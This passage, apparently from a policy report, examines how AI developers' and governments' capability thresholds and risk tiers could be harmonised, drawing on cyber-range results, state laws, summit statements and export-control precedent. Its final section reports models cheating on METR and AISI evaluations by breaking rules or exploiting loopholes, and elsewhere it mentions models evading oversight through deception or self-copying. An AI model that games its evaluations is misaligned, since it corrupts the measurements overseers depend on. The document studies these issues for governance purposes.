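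Anterola and colleagues instead specify how a future trigger would work. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would run many simulations based on those estimates. The trigger would fire if the 90th-percentile result passed a ratio fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the chance of success. The help would have to come in acquiring materials, preparing the weapon or delivering it. Taken literally, the rule is cautious, because it would fire if about a tenth of the simulations showed a doubling.

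The developers' wording can't replace this missing evidence. Their lower biological thresholds all mean roughly the same thing, but Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the company's lower threshold. Every company would have the same problem applying a common minimum based on that wording.

### Measuring the pace of AI research

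The proposed trigger for AI research is based on the speed of progress, because nobody has a good way to estimate the harm from automated research. Anterola and colleagues looked for a rule that the three main developers had in effect already accepted. OpenAI's Critical level includes progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, with automation as a plausible main cause.

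These thresholds can describe the same gain. A company working at double speed gains an extra year of progress in one year. At five times the normal speed, it gains four extra months every month, so it gains the same extra year in three months. The proposed common trigger is therefore five times the trend for at least three months. Google DeepMind's wording, that AI progress has substantially accelerated, is broad enough to cover this trigger.

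To measure progress, Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They compare a company's new model with an earlier one:

*rate of progress = (new score − earlier score) ÷ time between releases*

The trigger fires if this rate is at least five times the company's baseline rate and the releases are at least three months apart. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, because a moving baseline would rise with the acceleration and make it harder to detect.

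Mythos Preview scored about 161 points on Anthropic's version of the index, against 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview's rate was about 2.7 times that baseline, well short of five times.

The two companies' thresholds match only if the acceleration lasts as long as the calculation assumes. Suppose a company progressed at 2.5 times the trend for two years. It would make five years of progress, three more than the trend, without ever reaching five times the trend. That is three times the extra progress needed to set off the trigger. Anthropic's threshold could cover this case, but the common minimum would not. Adding a second condition, based on the total extra progress since a fixed date, would fix this.

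The trigger also fires late, because developers made the measured gain before they had the new model to help them. Anterola and colleagues concede this and argue that every company should be willing to accept a late trigger. They also recognise that a company could delay a release to lower its measured rate, and that extra computing power, rather than automation, might speed up progress. They answer the second point by arguing that faster progress makes other risks worse whatever its cause.

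This is still the easiest of the three triggers to apply, since an outsider can calculate it from published scores and dates. But the method now measures cyber in dollars, biology in casualties and AI research in speed, so it can put two companies' cyber thresholds on one scale but can't show whether a cyber tier and an AI research tier are equally serious.

### Standard risk tiers

Caputo and colleagues would standardise whole risk tiers, not just a minimum. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They think cyber is well suited to this, because minor AI-assisted attacks will probably appear in incident reports before major ones do. Where usable numbers aren't available, as with loss of control, assessors would compare the system with a set of agreed scenarios or, if that doesn't work either, judge it by its capabilities.

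They also point out that the public bears the combined risk from all developers, while most discussion covers one company's procedures at a time. This is a good argument for a common unit. If five companies each report in dollars the harm their models add, a regulator can at least start to add up the figures, although some of the harm would overlap.

In the memo, Caputo and colleagues also handle noisy tests differently. They recommend safety buffers so that measurement error doesn't put a borderline system in a lower tier, with larger buffers at the higher tiers and where measurements are poor. Using a lower confidence bound has the opposite effect, because assessors act only once they have good evidence of danger.

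The difference is large with only ten runs. By the exact method, a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate as high as 31%. To rule out a rate of 5%, testers would need 72 runs without a success. A common minimum could combine the two approaches, using the lower bound to decide when a developer must add safeguards and the upper bound to decide when it has tested enough to go without them.

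### Shared access tiers

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose common tiers for who may use a model. The first tier is for learning, and its models would be deliberately limited so that anyone could download them. The second is for research and development, and would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. In the third, only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and developers would not publish the weights.

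An assessor would judge a system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these indicates:

*tier = max(capability tier, autonomy tier, field tier, purpose and safety tier)*

A model that a company offers as a school tutor would still go into the third tier if it could also work for long periods with authority to act on its own.

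Each developer has its own entry rules for vetted users, a problem that a common minimum doesn't address. Toh and Jain propose that a standards body publish the conditions for each tier across countries, while national AI safety institutes assign the tiers. This could help, but it requires a classifying authority, which a common minimum doesn't need.

Toh and Jain have not tested their proposal by classifying actual models, and their curves relating access to capability are only illustrations. They set the boundary of the top tier mainly by tests of dangerous capabilities, in line with developers' existing thresholds. Those thresholds differ, so an assessor would still have to choose between them or find a common minimum first.

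### Laws with shared definitions and separate tiers

Some lawmakers already let each developer define its own tiers. The provision METR quoted from the European Union's code of practice, for example, requires a company to define a tier that its model has not yet reached. This keeps the company from running out of tiers, but it doesn't make one company's tiers match another's.

California and New York have gone further by agreeing on the harm that developers must plan for. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York replaced its planned "safety and security protocol" with California's "frontier AI framework", in which a developer sets out how it handles catastrophic risk. New York also adopted California's definition of a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends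 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a very harmful incident. The casualty and damage figures are the same as California's. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of its developer or user.

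This shared definition is narrower than the developers' own cyber thresholds in one respect. If a criminal directed every step of a $2 billion cyberattack with a model's help, the cyber part of the definition would probably not cover the attack, because a human was in charge. But OpenAI's High level covers a model that automates finding and exploiting useful flaws, whoever directs the attack.

The laws let developers set their own thresholds. California's statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A California State Assembly analysis of the bill noted that it set no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer only has to explain whether and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk.

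Even so, publication lets the public compare what the companies have written, including the separate framework in which Anthropic covers cyber offence.

### The penalty for a broken promise

A large developer in California faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its own framework, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither penalty applies to a developer merely because its thresholds are weak.

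Suppose one company promises extra safeguards for any model that completes the simulated attack once in ten runs. If it releases such a model without them, the state can fine it. A rival sets its threshold at nine completions in ten and releases a model that completes eight, with no extra safeguards. The rival has kept its promise, so it owes no fine, although its model is probably more dangerous. Both states also penalise false or misleading statements, but a company that openly publishes a weak threshold hasn't misled anyone.

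A developer can also loosen a strict threshold later. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that California requires the developer to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require anyone to approve the change. Lawyers have a reason to recommend lenient or vague thresholds from the start, because a precise promise is easier to break. A fine for a first violation can't exceed 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face one, so reputation may matter more than the money.

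Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring every framework to apply safeguards by the time a model reaches an agreed trigger. They could leave the choice of test to a standards body or agency, which could replace the test when it no longer suits newer models. Developers could run the test, and outside auditors could repeat it. This would require giving someone authority over the common rule, but not classifying every model.

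New York may be the easiest place to begin. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Every three months, large developers will normally have to send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office can then compare several companies' methods. From 2028 it must also publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

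## The case for tiers agreed between governments

New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own rules in the state, but it can't stop a criminal from using a model that a foreign company offers to everyone. A national tier has the same weakness. As an invented example, suppose the United States limits a model to vetted users, which shuts out 100 criminal groups that want it. Twenty give up, and 80 switch to a public service in another country that gives them 90% as much help. The restriction removes only 28% of the help the groups would have had (100 − 80 × 0.9). If that country's government used the same threshold and also required vetting, the groups would lose access to both models.

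A country that acts alone also puts its own developers at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. A common threshold can remove that disadvantage, and governments, unlike companies in a voluntary body, can put the threshold into law. They could agree on a common minimum and each apply it at home, without needing a world authority to assign each model to a tier.

### What companies promised at Seoul

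Governments came closest to agreeing on shared tiers in May 2024, when Britain and South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company promised to publish a safety framework stating when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. A company would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that threshold. The companies were to take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate", and publish their frameworks before the next full summit, in Paris in early 2025.

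The promise did not create a common threshold. As the law firm Freshfields explains, each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable, so two companies could both keep the promise while accepting very different levels of danger. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, welcomed the commitments but said that thresholds need to be interoperable.

Follow-through was uneven. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025, but two were from NVIDIA and Magic, which were not among the sixteen original signatories, so the count covered at most ten of the sixteen. Two of those ten, Naver and Cohere, had no capability thresholds. That may not break the promise, which let companies define intolerable risk in other ways, but it leaves outsiders with little to compare.

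### What ministers promised, and what later summits did

The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

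The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this the first agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds". The statement itself is more cautious, as its passages on thresholds don't use the word "shared" and leave open whether every country would adopt the same ones.

The ministers named two dangers, that a model might give meaningful help to people trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They did not name cyberattacks, which later caused the first open disputes over releasing a model. Their possible criteria also mixed capability with safeguards, reach and the setting in which people use a model. That made them closer to risk tiers than to capability tiers, and governments would find risk tiers harder to share.

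China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign (MLex, 2024). A Chinese company had promised to set its own thresholds, but its government had not joined the work on common ones.

The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) drops the subject, with no threshold and no plan to set one. It notes the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, then covers access, jobs and energy. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

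Work on thresholds did continue at Paris, in a side session for outside experts held by Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. People from the nuclear and aviation industries joined Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and others. According to the OECD's account, participants broadly agreed on which fields to watch but warned against applying one standard to all of them, since there is a long record of cybercrime and almost none of loss of control. Some doubted that AI could have numerical limits like those in aviation. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. The session left open how to measure, how to coordinate and what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

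A year later, a less demanding declaration won wider support at the New Delhi summit. The declaration, printed in full in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration signed by US, Russia, China* (2026), recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and mentions a voluntary library of tools and benchmarks. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Companies made voluntary pledges alongside it, the first of them about gathering evidence on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

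| Text | Who endorsed it | United States | China | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Plan to identify them before Paris |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs | No | Yes | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations | Yes | Yes | None |

The only summit text that both the United States and China endorsed is the one that deals least with dangerous capabilities. Three summits are too few to prove that wide membership prevents governments from agreeing on a threshold, and the hosts also had different priorities. Still, starting with a smaller group looks more promising.

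### What experts would accept

The best evidence on how much agreement there is comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The researchers invited 379 experts to react to 98 statements in September and October 2024, and 166 took part, though many skipped some questions. Participants came in similar numbers from universities, government, business and civil society. Almost half of those who gave a country were in the United States or Britain. The published breakdown groups together everyone outside four Western countries, so it doesn't show how many, if any, were in China.

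Answers ran from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. These are some of the averages:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Governments should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers and others should set them | 1.08 |
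| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The experts wanted harmonised thresholds but did not want governments to set them in private. An agreement between governments would suit them better if it gave companies, researchers and the public a formal role in drafting it.

They agreed much less about what to harmonise. Most supported several tiers of capability thresholds (0.90). For risk thresholds, they rejected a single tier (−0.67), were neutral on two (0.02) and weakly supported more than two (0.50), though a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed with that option.

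Justifying thresholds posed a similar problem. Experts liked basing capability thresholds on threat models (1.05), which describe how a model could lead to harm, but also thought the lack of agreed threat models made thresholds hard to set (1.06). For risk thresholds, they gave nearly equal and fairly mild support to expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis. These methods can lead to different limits. A government that copies aviation would set a very strict limit, while one that weighs costs and benefits might accept far more risk from a model that also speeds up medical research.

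Schuett and colleagues warn that the survey may have made thresholds seem desirable, because it included no question about whether they were the right tool. The survey also predates the models that made cyber capabilities an urgent problem for governments, so opinions may have become firmer since.

### How far Chinese and Western schemes agree

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) offers a more hopeful view of the politics. This opinion article, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, argues that the major powers are coming to agree on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape human control.

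The article cites two Chinese schemes as support. The first, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, requires developers to test for extreme risks before release. The second, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has a separate tier for advanced systems, which according to the article starts near 10^26 training operations. South Korea uses roughly the same figure as a reference point, alongside capability and social impact, and a draft bill in the American Congress proposes something similar.

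On this basis, the article backs an international reference band of 10^26 to 10^27 operations, combined with evidence of unusual capabilities. But the top of the band is ten times the bottom, so two countries could set thresholds within it and still disagree about a model. The European threshold and the earlier American one also differed by a factor of ten, and the European threshold is below the band.

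The list of four dangers is also less settled than the article suggests. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, and the Seoul ministers left out cyber. More importantly, agreement that biological weapons belong on the list doesn't establish where a tier begins. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the attacker differently. To know whether a Chinese threshold matches either company's, an assessor would need its exact wording on who gets help, how much help they get and what that help is compared with. The article doesn't quote the Chinese wording for biology or cyber, so it is evidence of shared worries and testing habits, but little evidence that the tiers are equivalent.

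### The United States and China

After high-level talks near San Francisco in 2023, the United States and China sent delegations to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI. The Chinese side treated American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, who was the American national security adviser during the talks, told the newspaper that Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

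Beijing's suspicion is reasonable from its point of view, because a limit on capability helps whoever is ahead when it takes effect. A common minimum that requires only safeguards is less one-sided, but if it restricted open weights, it would burden Chinese developers most, since they make many of the best open models.

Alarm over Claude Mythos Preview revived talks between the United States and China in 2026. In late September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to keep talking. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

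The channel needs a different kind of threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

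Incident thresholds apply to events and capability tiers apply to models, so a fairly weak model could cross an incident threshold by shutting down a hospital, while a model at OpenAI's Critical level might never cause a reportable incident. But a government that receives a warning will want to know what the model involved can do, and sharing the model's tier would be a quick way to tell it without handing over test results.

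Later exchanges came closer to the subject of tiers. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). If they did, they could at least learn whether they measure the same things.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Both armies could follow that rule about use without sorting any models into tiers. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described a larger agreement, but reported that the leaders had discussed superintelligence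 without going into its definition. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The phrase "minimum guardrails" is weak evidence of a threshold, because it could mean anything from a telephone line to a common minimum.

The setting was unpromising. Three days earlier, Washington had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which China opposed, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the gathering, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September results might already be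 close to the most the relationship would allow.

### Export control lists as a precedent

States that distrust each other have shared a list of dangerous technologies before. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 members, including the United States, Britain, Russia and India. They agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides whether to license a particular export. Exporters work out whether their products fit an entry, and their governments make the final decision, because the Arrangement has no classifying authority.

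A capability tier could work the same way. Governments would agree on the wording, developers would test their models against it, and each country would decide who may use a model in that tier and for what.

The Arrangement's record on hacking tools shows the main difficulty. In 2013 members added an entry on "intrusion software", roughly software built to get past a device's defences and take data or run outside commands. They were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. The entry controlled the systems used to create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

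The European Union added the wording to its own list at the end of 2014. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, security companies and researchers protested that it would also cover ordinary defensive work. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing code that exploits it, and under a broad reading, they could need a licence to send the details to a software maker abroad. The department withdrew the proposal and reopened discussions with the other members. In 2017 they agreed on exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to cyber incidents, and the United States adopted its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement.

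Governments had agreed on every word of the entry but still differed over what it covered. AI thresholds contain vaguer phrases, such as OpenAI's "reasonably hardened" targets, so a shared text would need worked examples and common tests from the start. The history also shows that members can fix a bad entry without a central authority if they have time.

AI developers may release new capabilities faster than governments can agree on tiers for them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls, normally revises its lists once a year, while a developer can release a much more capable model within months. Its members can also fail to agree at all. They have struggled to agree on new entries since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in 2024 several, including the United States and Britain, introduced similar controls on quantum computers and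 chipmaking equipment outside the Arrangement. An AI tier adopted through the Arrangement would need Russia's consent and would not cover China, the second-largest AI power, which has never been a member.

A better design might be a small group that agrees on broad wording by consensus and lets technical staff update the tests by majority vote. Members would then have to follow changes they had voted against, which the United States in particular seems unlikely to accept.

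### Open weights

Even a perfect agreement between governments could quickly lose its effect if someone published the weights of a model in a restricted tier, because no government can recall the copies. This could happen even if only one country stayed outside the agreement.

The American framework reportedly does not address this problem. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the unpublished text says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced families of open Chinese models.

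The practical argument for the exemption is that a review before release can't do much about a model already on thousands of computers. But the exemption gives open developers an advantage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought it could boost Chinese companies, which the administration probably doesn't want. American officials have considered other measures, including limits on which Chinese models American companies may use. Such limits might protect those companies from a compromised model, but they wouldn't stop a criminal in a third country from getting the model.

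Separate thresholds for open models were among the most divisive ideas in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. Respondents from the private sector leaned against them (−0.42), while the rest leaned in favour (0.52).

A restriction on closed models achieves less when open models are close behind them. The average gap across general benchmarks is a poor guide to this, because an open model could be a year behind in most subjects but only weeks behind in finding software flaws. Governments would need to run each tier's tests on the leading open models as well as on new closed ones, or they would not notice when a restricted capability had become common.

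### When to lower a tier

Suppose two governments restrict a model to vetted users because of its cyber abilities, and six months later a company elsewhere publishes the weights of a model that does equally well on the same tests. Several developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards in this situation, because restricting the first model would no longer stop many attackers. If each government relaxed its restrictions whenever it chose, the same tier would soon carry different restrictions in different countries, so a shared scale needs a common rule for when to relax them.

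The Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists generally exempt software that is in the public domain, so publishing a program ends the controls on it. If AI tiers had the same exemption, a developer could escape the restrictions by releasing its model's weights, which is the very act the tier is supposed to prevent. A government that disliked the agreement could undo a tier by encouraging one of its companies to do the same.

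It would be safer to leave the model in its tier and relax only the duties that no longer do any good. The model still has the capabilities that put it there, but its *marginal risk* has fallen, meaning that it adds less risk to what people can already do with other models and tools. Vetting users and guarding the weights against theft achieve less once an equally capable model is free to download. Checks on how a company's own agents behave are as useful as before, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been no safer if a rival had published similar weights. Duties should be relaxed only for models no more capable than the open model has been shown to be in independent tests, so that a stronger closed model keeps its restrictions.

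A government restriction that lasts only a few months can still help cyber defenders a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and vetted defenders use it to fix 150 a month. If an equally capable open model appears after six months, defenders will have fixed 900 of the flaws, leaving attackers 100 to exploit on a fully updated computer. If the closed model had been released to everyone on the first day, attackers could have started on all 1,000.

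Many people install updates late, which reduces the benefit. If each fix reached only 60% of computers, the average computer would have 460 open flaws (the 100 that nobody had fixed plus 40% of the other 900). That is still less than half the original 1,000, and the fixes stay in place after the restriction ends.

Defenders can do less with a delay in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but six months is a short time to develop and test a vaccine and produce enough of it. Governments could use the time to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA or to stock protective equipment, but much of the population would remain exposed. A common rule could therefore set a different waiting period for each field, so that after an open model catches up, restrictions stay in force longer for biological capabilities than for cyber capabilities.

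## The case for waiting, and whether assessors would agree

Every arrangement described so far depends on someone measuring what a model can do. If the measurement is poor, everyone who relies on the shared tier inherits the mistake. This is the main argument for not sharing tiers yet, and the recent history of cyber tests supports it.

In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends and succeeded almost every time on the institute's longest tasks. A government that had planned a year of reviews around the first estimate would have expected models to handle tasks 2.8 times as long by the end of it, but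 the second estimate implies tasks 5.9 times as long.

Having many competing tests also helped correct a mistake. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview at first looked little better than GPT-5.5 because many of the benchmarks used to compare them were close to saturated. Newer benchmarks, including ExploitBench, then showed that Mythos Preview was much better at turning known flaws into working attacks. If developers and governments had agreed on the older tests at the start of 2026, they might well have put both models in the same tier.

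Some abilities have no good test. OpenAI's High level covers models that automate the discovery of useful flaws, but Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported, which in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. The increase could mean that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, or that people were spending far more on the search, since Anthropic's programme for defenders included up to $100 million in credits.

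A poor threshold would be hard to remove once laws, contracts and access programmes referred to it. Caputo and colleagues, who want standard tiers, grant that the variety of current approaches has helped people experiment. A survey by Schuett and colleagues found that experts disagree about how many risk tiers there should be.

These weaknesses justify waiting only if they would lead careful assessors to put the same model in different tiers. The best public evidence on that comes from AISI's simulated company network.

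### The 32-step attack

AISI's simulation, "The Last Ones", has four subnets and about 20 machines, with weaknesses common in real companies, such as unpatched software and reused passwords. The model starts with access to the network, explores it, and has to break into one machine after another until it controls everything. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test on a network with no defenders, where the model loses nothing by setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, and can't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

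The table combines AISI's results with those collected by Anterola and colleagues. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens unless the table lists a different limit.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 1.7, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
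| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 22 | 1, 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, version released to partners (April 2026) | – | 6 of 10 |

The direction is clear, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex only five times each with the full budget. By the exact method, five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 52%. A rate near 52% is implausible, because both models got only about a third of the way through on average. But five runs are too few to establish the rate of below 5% that Anterola and colleagues list.

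### Three results for GPT-5.5

The different figures for GPT-5.5 all come from AISI's testing. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that AISI had seen it complete an attack in one of ten runs. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI announced on 30 April a rate of two in ten for GPT-5.5 and three in ten for Mythos Preview. In May, AISI reported three in ten for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

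AISI's May post doesn't explain why the GPT-5.5 figure rose. A likely reason is that AISI tested a different version. OpenAI had given it both the launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the May chart as showing "GPT-5.5-Cyber". Chance alone could also explain all three figures. A model with a true success rate of 20% will complete one, two or three attacks out of ten about 77% of the time.

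April's "2 of 10" and May's "3 of 10" are both accurate reports, but neither establishes GPT-5.5's true success rate. The difference could still decide the model's tier. Under a version of the common cyber trigger that requires good evidence of a success rate above 5%, GPT-5.5 would have met the trigger in May but not in April.

The dates also matter when comparing companies. Anterola and colleagues compare GPT-5.5's April figure with Mythos Preview's May figure, which makes Anthropic's model seem to succeed three times as often. When AISI reported on both models together, GPT-5.5 had two successes and Mythos Preview had three in April, and in May they had three and six.

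AISI certainly tested two different versions of Mythos Preview, first an early one and later the one that Anthropic had released to its partners. The released version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten runs. Epoch AI thinks the change of version explains much of the public argument over whether Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5, because some people were citing results for the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5.

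Even here, the company network result alone would not prove that the model had improved. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as three against six would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The industrial result and the other benchmarks make a real improvement much more likely.

### Budgets, scoring and testers

AISI limits each attempt at its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over several years. The limit can hide what a model can do. Of the six tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five under the limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. Two assessors who set different token limits could therefore disagree about the same model on the same task without either making a mistake.

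Assessors also count success differently. AISI averages the results of separate attempts on its ranges, while OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts at each of its own simulated networks and counts a pass if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would score 5% by AISI's method but have a 56% chance of passing by OpenAI's.

AISI's hardest short tasks show the effect with real models. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of them with one attempt and 90.5% with five. The older GPT-5.4 solved 71.4% with five. Comparing GPT-5.4's five-attempt score with GPT-5.5's single-attempt score would make the older model look better.

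Different testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it and found only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, but AISI saw it finish a network attack that GPT-5.3-Codex had never finished. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.5's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 26%, up from 9% for GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on the same scenarios, so the two models look much closer there than in AISI's May results.

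These organisations ran different tests, so their findings don't contradict each other. They did not assign tiers, but OpenAI placed the model at High, partly because the model had not produced a complete working attack on real targets. The outside results are compatible with that placement, which suggests that assessors can disagree a good deal about scores and still agree on a broad tier. Anterola and colleagues note that no independent group has replicated AISI's network results, which would be the most direct check, so it is unknown whether a second institute would get the same figures.

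### When a model cheats

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that it can complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR usually counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

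R&D World reports what happened when METR scored the same runs in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | About 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed most of the evidence from several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Suppose a shared tier began at 40 hours. Assessors looking at the same runs would place GPT-5.6 Sol below that threshold if they counted cheating as failure and above it under the other two rules.

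AISI has found cheating in cyber tests too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%, at which about three in four sets of ten runs would include at least one case of cheating. If one success is enough to raise a model's tier, the assessor's ruling on a run with cheating could decide the tier.

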